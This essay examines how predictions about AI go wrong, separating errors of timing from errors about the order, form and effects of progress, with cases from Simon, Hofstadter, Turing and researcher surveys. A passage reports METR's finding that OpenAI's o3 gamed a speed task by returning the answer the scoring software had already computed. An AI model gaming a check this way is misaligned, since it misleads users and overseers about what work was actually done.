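# Were AI experts surprised by how fast AI moved or by what actually happened?

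## Two ways a prediction about AI can be wrong

Researchers, companies and professional forecasters often predict what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do and when. They can be wrong about the timing, with machines mastering a task earlier or later than predicted. They can also be wrong about what happens, because other abilities come first, the abilities appear in a different kind of machine, or their use has consequences nobody expected.

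After the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper asked on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023 whether the pace of progress had surprised experts as much as journalists, and concluded that it had. They quote, among others, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who told a US Senate committee that a "giant leap" had surprised him and many others. His remark could describe either mistake, because a leap can surprise people by happening earlier than they expected or in an area where they expected none.

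In a *speed error*, the predicted event happens, but earlier or later than expected. In a *kind error*, something different happens, whatever the date. A speed error is simple to correct. Someone who expected a machine in 2040 and gets it in 2030 can move the remaining dates earlier and keep the same plans. Losing ten years of preparation may do serious harm, but the preparation already done was for the right thing. After a kind error, the plans may be useless because they were made for something that didn't happen.

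The European Union ran into this problem while drafting its AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by its uses. Software for screening job applicants could face strict obligations and a spam filter would not, as Uuk (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act... It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Developers then released models that could each support thousands of applications. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* judged the draft a poor fit for these models because, like older product liability law, it assumed that each product had a single purpose. The Council and the Parliament added rules for general-purpose models. Those rules, apart from the article on fines, took effect on 2 August 2025, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*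 (2026).

A new timetable would not have been enough. If hiring software had only arrived five years early, the Commission could have kept its categories and brought the deadlines forward. Still, the damage was limited because lawmakers were negotiating the bill and could amend it. Uuk also thinks the popular story that ChatGPT blindsided negotiators is incomplete.

### Order, form and effect

One type of kind error is the *order error*, in which abilities arrive in a different sequence from the one predicted. Forecasters can easily make this mistake if they assume that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described leading systems that could write code and answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the 352 AI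 researchers who answered a 2016 survey got the overall timing "just right". But Planned Obsolescence noted that they expected language skills too late and game-playing and robotics too early.

A *form error* is a mistake about what kind of system or method will produce an ability. Bengio and colleagues distinguish narrow AI, which does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess, from general-purpose AI, which does many. Much of the general-purpose AI now in use consists of *language models*, which developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Someone who correctly predicted good machine translation and good machine programming, but expected them to come from two unrelated products, made a form error.

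In an *effect error*, the ability arrives as expected but its consequences differ from those predicted. Science fiction writers have long worried about this. Isaac Asimov remarked in 1953 that predicting the automobile in 1880 was easy but predicting a traffic problem was very hard. Robert Heinlein said in 1966 that he knew of no writer who had foreseen how the car would change American courtship. *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution* (O'Toole, 2025) traces both remarks to their sources.

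In an article from about 1970 on life in the year 2001, the novelist Arthur C. Clarke described a chief engineer of the British post office who thought England had no use for the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys. Clarke called this a failure of imagination, because the engineer could see the telephone only as a substitute for something he already had. Clarke himself made an error about speed in the same article. He expected homes to have, within ten years, a console with a screen, a camera and a keyboard for exchanging pictures and text with anyone. Such machines reached ordinary homes roughly two decades later than he predicted.

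The extreme case is the *unasked question*, where forecasters were never asked to predict a development because nobody had thought of it. If a pollster in 1880 had asked a hundred engineers when the automobile would arrive, historians could grade every answer but would find nothing about traffic jams. Better engineers would not have changed that, because the pollster didn't ask about traffic. There is also an old philosophical argument that nobody can predict a new idea without already having it. If it is right, some developments are beyond the reach of any questionnaire.

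Forecasting in principle covers more than dates. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Academies, 2010) includes timing in its definition alongside a technology's invention, characteristics, dimensions, performance and rate of diffusion. But a date is far easier to check than a characteristic, so errors about timing are more likely to be noticed.

### Five milestones in three worlds

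A *milestone* is a described task, such as folding laundry, for which we can date AI's first success. Suppose a forecaster picks five milestones, expects AI to reach them in years 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and assumes each will need a separate system. We can see the difference between the two kinds of error by comparing this invented forecast with what happens in three different worlds.

| Milestone | Forecast | World A | World B | World C |
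|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a novel | 2 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Reading X-rays | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Writing software | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Driving a taxi | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Folding laundry | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Average year | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Average miss, in years | | 3 | 4.8 | 0 |

In World A, the forecaster is wrong only about speed, by a factor of two. By the end of year 2, the forecaster has seen two milestones arrive in half the expected time, and can get the three remaining dates exactly right by halving them.

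In world B, the average date matches the forecast, and so does the running count of one milestone by year 2, two by year 4, and so on up to five. Anyone who tracked only the overall pace would call the forecast perfect, although laundry came first and translation last. A government that had retrained its translators in year 1 and put off retraining laundry workers until year 9 would have helped the wrong people. Shifting or stretching the whole timetable cannot fix this error, because the order stays the same.

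The error in world B also consists of wrong dates, ranging from eight years early to eight years late. It counts as an error of kind because the misses are unequal enough to change the order of events. If they had been unequal but left the order intact, the forecaster would have made only an uneven error of speed.

In world C, every predicted date is right, but one system does all five jobs, learning a new one every two years. The forecaster's readers had prepared for five industries, each with its own safety tests. Instead, one company's product works in the hospital, the taxi and the laundry, so a single fault can appear in all three at once.

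Anyone who compares the columns of dates will find the errors in worlds A and B, but not the one in world C. Its dates match the forecast, and the error is in the number of systems. A grader would have a better chance of catching that error if the forecast were a *scenario*, a connected written account of how events might unfold. Its author would probably have mentioned that the five machines were separate products, and the grader could mark that sentence wrong.

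### What a score can register

Forecasters often give probabilities instead of dates: a 70% chance, say, that AI will drive a taxi by year 8. When the time comes, somebody has to rule on how the question turned out, under rules set beforehand. That ruling is the question's *resolution*. The usual measure of accuracy is then the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probabilities given and what happened, where 1 stands for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not". Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.8 to the taxi and 0.3 to the laundry, and only the taxi arrives in time:

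The squared gap between forecast and outcome is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for the taxi and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 for the laundry. The Brier score is the average of the two, (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065.

A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25, and one who is completely confident in the wrong answer every time scores 1. The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would give forecasters no reason to state anything but their real opinion. His version adds up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and has to be halved to match the one used here. In his example, ten rain forecasts score 0.19, or 0.095 after halving. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the halved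 scale.

Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but announces *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The announcement doesn't affect *p*(1 − *p*), and (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

None of this helps with world C. Suppose there are five questions, one for each milestone, asking whether AI will have reached it by the end of year 5. A fully confident forecaster with the timetable above gives a probability of 1 for translation and X-rays and 0 for the rest. In world A, three of those answers are wrong, for a Brier score of 0.6. In world B, four are wrong, for a score of 0.8. In world C, none are wrong, for a perfect score of 0. A sixth question, on whether one system would do all five tasks, would have exposed the error if someone had thought to ask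 it.

The same limit applies to the best forecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The name comes from a project launched in 2011 by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on geopolitical events and the organisers gathered the top 2% of the first year into elite teams. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* recounts that the organisers had to word each question so that nobody could dispute the outcome. This restricts a tournament to developments that someone can describe exactly in advance. Superforecasters have shown that they answer such questions well, but not that they are better than other people at thinking of the questions.

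AI forecasters also often use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test problems for scoring AI systems. One, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics contests for strong high-school students. A percentage on MATH is easy to predict and check. But a program that can only do mathematics and a language model that also writes poetry will get the same score if they give the same answers, so checking a benchmark forecast may not reveal a form error.

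Some evidence suggests that foreseeing an event and predicting its date are different skills. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared forecasting methods across many technologies. Asking experts produced the most forecasts of events that came about. Quantitative methods, such as *trend extrapolation* (continuing a quantity's past growth into the future), were the most accurate overall. The researchers concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so adding or subtracting a standard number of years would not have improved them. The finding about whether events happen covers only events that somebody had named, and it counts an event as having happened even if it came about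 by an unexpected method.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list on a scale that came close to separating the two kinds of error. The grades were 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops", just wrong) and 5 ("What?"). "Not Yet" roughly corresponds to an error about speed, and "Oops" to an error about what would happen. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), the experts judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate, whereas Kahn and Wiener had probably expected 90 to 95%.

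It is hard to say how much of that shortfall was only lateness. Albright averaged the experts' marks, so a forecast that four of them called "Okay" and four called "Oops" scored 3, the same as one that all eight called "Not Yet". "Not Yet" is also a provisional verdict, because nobody can tell a late development from one that will never come until it arrives. Human hibernation got some of the worst marks on the list, but it could in principle still arrive, which would make that forecast an error about speed.

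### When a wrong method produces a wrong date

The two errors can also be linked, because people often estimate a date from an idea of how a machine would do the task. In 1997, for example, after IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told George Johnson of *The New York Times* that computers might need a hundred years or even longer to beat humans at the board game Go. Google's AlphaGo defeated the Go master Lee Sedol 19 years later. Hut told Johnson "I was way off" in a follow-up article that the Deccan Herald reprinted in 2016.

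Deep Blue won at chess mainly by searching ahead through enormous numbers of moves, and Go has far too many possible continuations for that. The pessimists therefore thought a Go program would need something closer to human intuition, which seemed very far away. Johnson wrote in 1997 that a computer victory at Go would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing.

AlphaGo's builders trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, on millions of moves by human players. They then had the program play against itself, and combined what it had learned with a search that samples possible moves at random. So the sceptics of 1997 were right that search alone would not be enough and that a program would have to recognise patterns. They were wrong to think that this required anything like a human mind. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out after the match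 that AlphaGo could recognise patterns only on Go boards, and could not have coped even with a similar game under different rules.

If Hut had said twenty years instead of a hundred, his date would have been almost exactly right. But anyone who combined it with Johnson's account of what a victory would mean would still have expected machines in 2016 to have something close to human intelligence.

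## What individual experts said thinking machines would be like

### Chess

Forty years before Piet Hut guessed how long computers would need to master Go, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made a similar guess about chess. Simon presented it on 14 November 1957 in a Pittsburgh banquet speech he had written with Newell. They published the speech as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell 1958), and Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints the main passages. Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that computers would prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music of considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs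 or statements about them.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, thirty years after the deadline, so for chess this was an error of speed. (AI has since proved famous theorems as well.)

Simon and Newell's account of how it would happen did less well. They believed that a theory of heuristics, rules of thumb that usually lead to a good answer without guaranteeing one, would explain how people think and let computers think the same way. They used their theorem-proving program to predict how people would solve the same problems. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes a history of the field that describes how sure the young researchers of the time were about this. They thought that anyone who got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human thought.

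For each legal move, Deep Blue instead considered the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on for six or more steps, then chose the move that led to the best-scoring position. It could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, according to The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), whereas Kasparov could evaluate a few dozen before he had to decide. A computer thus became chess champion without producing a theory of the mind. Nearly seventy years after the speech, most theories in psychology are still not computer programs. The prediction that they would be looks more like an effect error than a late success, because it was mistaken about what good chess programs would lead to.

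The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was wrong about chess in another way. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as a person. If you offered it a game, it might tell you that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Hofstadter gave no date, so his mistake was a form error rather than one of timing. The machine that beat the champion could only play chess, and programs that could hold a conversation about poetry came 25 years after it.

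The computer scientist Ernest Davis defended Hofstadter in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Kasparov won a first match against Deep Blue in 1996. Davis agreed that events had disproved the prediction as Hofstadter wrote it. Deep Blue could not even work out whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. But Davis thought the match had also proved Hofstadter "profoundly right", because Kasparov won by stepping outside the game, seeing where the machine was weak and exploiting it. Davis added that this would still matter if a later program beat Kasparov, as one did the following year. It does still matter as a claim about reasoning, but Hofstadter predicted that a machine would need general intelligence to win, and the program that beat Kasparov did not have it.

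The Dish quotes Hofstadter as responding, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He wanted to know what thinking is, and Deep Blue's victory gave him no insight into that. His position is consistent, but he adopted it after a machine had passed a test he had once tied to general intelligence.

By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind about much more than chess. In *Doug Hofstadter*, an interview with Amy Jo Kim, he recalled learning to program around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program. Making such rigid machines behave fluidly seemed hundreds of years away. He expected them to approach the human level but never imagined that they would pass it. His core beliefs collapsed after Deep Blue, the Go programs, good machine translation and systems that wrote poetry, and he described the collapse as traumatic. Part of him now thought that machines would eclipse people within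 five years, part of him thought twenty, and part had no idea.

Hofstadter was very wrong about the speed, but he also told Kim about a different surprise. Language models are *feed-forward* networks, which means that signals pass through their artificial neurons in only one direction. In his books, he had located the self in loops, in a system's ability to represent itself and respond to what it represents. He would never have thought that anything deep could come out of a one-way network. (The program does form a kind of loop around the network, because it adds each new word to the text and runs the network again.) Even if someone had told him in 1979 that fluent machines would arrive in 2022, he would still have expected a different kind of machine.

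The 2023 Planned Obsolescence post *Language models surprised us* quoted only the part of this interview about speed, which was the post's subject. The post also used forecasting contests and surveys. In one 2021 contest, for example, forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and the best model scored 50%. Benchmark forecasts like these can't be used to tell whether somebody had expected a different sort of network. The post's closest example of surprise at the kind of machine, rather than the speed of progress, is Cotra's report of private conversations with researchers. Many of them were surprised specifically by how well GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could program and reason, even though they had already seen the free version of ChatGPT.

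### Turing's game

The mathematician Alan Turing came closer to describing what happened, although his date was also too early. In his *imitation game*, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man pretending to be a woman and a real woman, and has to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes, which means the machine would win at least 30% of games by about the year 2000. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this 30% was a forecast rather than the pass mark, and that the test was whether interrogators would be wrong as often as they were when the man played.

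For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game with 126 students and 158 online workers. Interrogators had five minutes to chat with a person and a program side by side, and the researchers analysed 1,023 games. Some of the language models had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators took the program for the human.

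| Program | Share of games won |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% |

Turing's forecast came true roughly a quarter of a century late. GPT-4.5 beat his 30% even without the persona, and with the persona, interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. A year earlier, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported a similar result from an easier version of the game, in which people talked to a single partner. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans 67% of the time.

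The length of the delay depends heavily on the threshold. ELIZA, a 1966 program that works by matching keywords, fooled the online workers in 27% of games, just short of Turing's figure. If the interrogators had been slightly more gullible, his forecast would have come true decades early. At a threshold of 50%, ELIZA falls far short, and the forecast is late by any reasonable reading.

Turing's forecast was about average interrogators, and better judges exist. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave 557 pairs of conversations from the 2025 experiment to automated judges. The human interrogators had picked the right partner in 55% of these pairs. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, in 89%, so the conversations contained differences that the people had missed. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports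 an experiment by researchers in Finland, who registered in advance a prediction that people would do better in a smaller language and culture. Their judges did no better than chance, although with only 36 games the experiment could have missed a modest advantage.

Turing also suggested how to build the machine. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working at that rate would need fifty years to write the whole thing by hand. He proposed starting instead with a "child machine" that had little built into it, and educating it. Rewards and punishments carry too little information to be the only way of teaching it, so it would also need a channel for language. He expected its teacher to know little about what was going on inside it. Developers today train a model on text first and use rewards afterwards, and they too have trouble saying what is going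 on inside.

Turing anticipated that the machine would make deliberate mistakes, because an interrogator could otherwise unmask it by its perfect arithmetic. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were most often right when they picked a witness as the human for not knowing something that any AI should know.

Training a machine turned out to be much less like educating a child than Turing expected. He guessed that it would take about as much work as raising a child, but language models are trained on far more text than any child could read. He also thought that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough and that the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough. The 405 billion adjustable numbers in Llama 3.1, at the usual 16 binary digits each, take up about 6,500 times the storage he proposed. By 2000 anyone could buy a computer with a billion digits of storage, but it could not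 play the imitation game. His optimism about hardware may help explain why his date was too early.

Turing's second forecast in the same paragraph has proved less accurate. He believed that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", but people still disagree about this even though the machine he described now exists. Hofstadter now credits language models with some thought, but he told Kim about people who dismiss everything the models produce as meaningless.

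### Ninety-five dates

Four famous predictions could be chosen selectively to make a point. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a much larger collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had found them by searching the literature. 95 of the predictions included a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong converted each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor had given a range.

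Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and those had put it about as far away as the others did. Armstrong and Sotala tested the popular joke that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had named a date within five years of their expected death.

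The 2012 study concluded that expertise added nothing to these predictions. The evidence is good that the experts disagreed and so could not all be right. It is weaker on who was closest, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, for example, some expert would have been exactly right, but the study could not have identified that person in 2012.

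Armstrong and Sotala explained the poor showing by noting that experts do well at tasks where they quickly find out whether they were right, while somebody who predicts AI decades ahead may never find out. They also distinguished between grind and insight. People can estimate fairly well how long a known amount of hard work will take, but not when somebody will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, since nobody could say when it would be proved. Many predictors had assumed that AI would arrive once computers were powerful enough, without showing that no new idea was needed.

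The study could not detect errors about what kind of machine would be built, because it discarded that information. If one person predicted a partly intelligent machine by 2020 and another predicted a superintelligent one by 2020, Armstrong recorded 2020 for both. He did this openly and for a sensible reason, since the two sorts of prediction were about equally common and he did not want to guess at corrections. But two people who expected very different worlds therefore count as agreeing. Armstrong and Sotala also listed other types of prediction, including scenarios and plans for building AI, but left them for later papers.

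### Early predictions in context

Muehlhauser checked the sources of many early predictions and found that some were less extravagant than their reputation. The first researchers were optimistic between about 1956 and 1973. Simon's best-known line, from 1960, is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", but in the next sentence he said that people would keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as handling objects in rough surroundings or serving customers face to face. Although his date was much too early, his list of what would stay human was rather good. It fits what researchers later called Moravec's paradox, that physical skills that come easily to people are often hard for machines.

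In 1970, *Life* magazine reported that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said a robot could explore the Moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. The forecast may therefore be the journalist's error rather than Minsky's misjudgment of how fast AI would move.

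Sceptics of the time said more about what form thinking machines would take than about when they would arrive. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer. Engineers could say what each component did in the computers of his day, but in the new type only whole groups of components would have an identifiable function. This is a fair description of a neural network, although such networks now run as programs on ordinary digital computers. Shannon's prediction about which research would lead there was less accurate. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from imitating nerve cells without a breakthrough in the study of the brain.

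The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods of early AI in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser expected it to be badly informed but concluded that it was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer when he apparently meant a digital computer programmed with hand-written rules. Language models disprove the literal claim but are evidence for the narrower one, because developers succeeded only after they gave up on writing the rules by hand.

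### What form advanced AI would take

In the 2000s a smaller group of writers began to describe machines far more capable than any that existed, mainly to work out whether they would be dangerous. They disagreed more about what form the machines would take than about when they would arrive. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project might discover how to build a machine that could improve its own design, and could then get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected many groups to build up knowledge and trade it, as in an economy, with none getting far ahead. He thought how much a system knew mattered more than how cleverly it was designed. He also thought detailed computer copies of human brains might come first.

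Language models don't fit either account well. Their basic design is fairly simple and very general, which supports Yudkowsky's side. They owe much of their ability to a huge amount of human writing, and several companies built comparable models within a year or two of one another, which supports Hanson's. But nobody has copied a brain, and no small team with a brilliant idea left everybody else behind.

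Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a criticism of the Singularity Institute in 2012. He thought it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps works out a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky argued that a far more powerful AI could work the same way, showing people plans without carrying them out. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023, which answered people's questions and left them to decide what to do, were much closer to this than to Yudkowsky's self-improving machine. But later evidence favours the writer Gwern Branwen's 2016 objection that tools would tend to become agents, because a system that can act gets more done and can learn from the results.

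The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about tools as well as agents in *Superintelligence* (2014). In one example, a programmer hands a task to a powerful AI. In the extreme case, the programmer writes a formal test of success and the AI searches until it finds something that passes, which might be a solution nobody intended. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* compares this with how programmers actually use language models. They describe what they want in ordinary English, and the model usually understands what they mean. The essay concludes that when Bostrom wrote, it was hard to imagine a general intelligence that did not pursue an explicit goal as hard as it could. It also grants that current models may have hidden goals or be dangerous in other ways.

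In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler expected companies to build a growing range of AI services, each with a limited job, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Together, these services could do anything a superintelligence could, without any one system having broad goals of its own. Language models resemble these services in that they mostly do the task they are given and then stop. But one model does both translation and a good deal of engineering, which Drexler expected separate systems to do.

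All of these comparisons would have had different results a few years earlier. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. One of them, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people had once expected the first general AI to look like AlphaGo. He said everyone now expected it to look like a language model, and he wondered whether they were making the same mistake again. Seven of those interviewed thought the first human-level AI would not be radically different from the models of the day, and four thought it would be. One of the four, Adam Gleave, pointed out that developers would eventually run out of text to train on.

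Developers next used a method from AlphaGo called *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. AlphaGo had learned first from human games and then by playing itself. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, similarly learned from human writing and then by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Developers then trained models in the same way to act as agents, which run programs, read the results and decide on the next step. The people who had expected something like AlphaGo were wrong about the language models of 2023 but partly right about those of 2025.

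Training also involves a formal test of success like the one Bostrom described. The user still writes in English, but during reinforcement learning the developer needs a rule for deciding which attempts succeeded, and the model may find an unintended way to satisfy it. In June 2025 METR, a group that tests AI models, described such behaviour in OpenAI's o3. When METR asked it to write a faster program, the model found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, and returned that. This is a small case of what Bostrom had warned about, but it only partly matches his picture, because nobody gave o3 a single explicit goal to pursue for as long as it ran.

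So a grader in 2023 would have raised Karnofsky's mark for his predictions and lowered Bostrom's, and a grader in 2025 would have had to change both. Once the predicted technology arrives, we know how wrong a prediction about its timing was, but our judgment of a prediction about its form may still change, because the first form to arrive may not last.

### Did GPT-4 refute the warnings about values?

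One dispute about these writers is over what they predicted. In 2007, Yudkowsky told a story about a machine that grants wishes. A man wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, and the building explodes and throws her out. To get what he wanted, he would have had to spell out everything he cared about, which nobody can do.

In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had weakened this argument. If you describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask whether it is good, it answers about as sensibly as an ordinary decent person. For example, it would not count an exploding building as a rescue. According to Barnett, Yudkowsky and his colleagues had thought it would be very hard to get a usable description of human values into a computer, and GPT-4 now provided one that anybody could consult. He stressed that he was not claiming they had said a superintelligence would fail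 to understand people.

Yudkowsky and others replied that he had still misread them. They said they had always expected a sufficiently clever machine to know what people want, and that the difficulty was making it care. Earlier writings are good evidence for this. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger published *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* in 2013, and Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an AI might understand perfectly well what its programmers had meant and still pursue the goal they had actually given it. The critics also doubted that GPT-4's judgement would be good enough. A very powerful system trying to please such a judge could look for outcomes that the judge would wrongly approve of.

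Barnett's point is strongest as a claim about the order in which abilities arrived. Models with a good grasp of everyday morality came before anything that could take over the world, and developers can use them to judge the behaviour of other models. Much of the early work assumed that people would have to choose a machine's goals before any machine was clever enough to help, and the earlier writers mostly did not plan for this advantage.

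But a quiz about values only tests whether a model can identify what people want. After o3 cheated, METR asked it whether this was what the user had wanted, and in all ten tries it answered no. This supports Yudkowsky and Bensinger's distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it, although it doesn't show that the gap will grow into a catastrophe. In ordinary use, the same sort of model usually does what people mean.

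### What a single prediction can show

Most of the predictions in this section are famous because of what happened afterwards. People quote Simon because computers took so long to win at chess, and Hofstadter because a machine won without being able to talk about poetry. Suppose a hundred experts had each guessed a different year, from 1960 to 2059, for the first computer chess champion. A historian could quote the expert who correctly guessed 1997 as evidence of foresight, or the one who guessed 1967 as evidence of hype, but readers couldn't tell from either quotation what the hundred as a whole believed.

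The surviving record may not be typical either. According to Muehlhauser, the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon machines would reach the human level. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. He also found that about 70% of 65 dated forecasts of human-level AI came from only three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Contractors for the Singularity Institute's successor, which had links to both of the later groups, had collected the forecasts. A search among ordinary machine learning researchers might have turned up quite different opinions.

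So we can't tell from these cases how often experts are wrong about the speed of AI progress and how often about what the machines will be like. The cases are more useful for seeing how a mistake came about if the predictor gave reasons. Hofstadter explained why he thought a chess champion would need general intelligence, so we can tell which step in his reasoning was wrong. A bare date like 1967 lets us tell only how far off the prediction was. To find out what most researchers expected, someone has to ask many of them the same questions before anyone knows the answers.

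## Surveys of AI researchers: dates and order of milestones

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues asked machine learning researchers to predict when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks. The tasks ranged from beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds to proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. The team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at one of two leading conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) answered (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). To keep the questionnaire short, they showed each person only some of the tasks, so most tasks received predictions from 24 to 52 people.

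The respondents had to say when each task would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. They didn't have to guess what companies would find worth doing, but this definition makes their answers awkward to grade. A published program that does the task shows that it was feasible, while the lack of one may only mean that nobody tried.

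Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents how many years it would take for the chance of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked others for the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. On this measure, respondents expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be feasible within ten years.

None of the 32 questions was about what kind of system would do the task, so the answers can show whether researchers misjudged the speed and order of progress, but not whether they expected the right kind of system.

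### Stretching and shuffling the dates

Patrick Levermore, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, graded the forecasts in February 2023. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) used only the answers to the first wording. For folding laundry, for example, the median answers were 2 years for a 10% chance, 5.5 years for 50% and 10 years for 90%.

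Levermore checked the forecasts six and a half years after the survey. A laboratory that wanted to do a task should have done it within a year of its becoming feasible, so he used what the experts had expected by 5.5 years. He gave each task the highest of the three probabilities whose date had passed by then. Laundry got 50%. High-school history essays, with median answers of 2, 7 and 15 years, got 10%. For a few tasks, such as proving publishable theorems, even the first date had not passed, and he rounded those up to 10%.

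He then judged that AI had publicly done ten of the 32 tasks, though he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. The experts had expected about nine. He then calculated the Brier score for the original forecasts and for several altered versions. A few days later he changed his verdict on two tasks, and the LessWrong version of *Scoring forecasts* gives the revised figures.

| Forecasts | Original score | Revised score |
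|---|---|---|
| As the experts gave them | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.5 times further away | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Every date 1.2 times further away | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Every date 1.2 times nearer | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.5 times nearer | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Stretching or shrinking every date tests only whether the experts misjudged the overall speed. If they had been consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, one of these changes should have improved their score, but none did. Shuffling the dates keeps the overall speed but destroys the order. This gave the worst score, which Levermore took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would move fastest.

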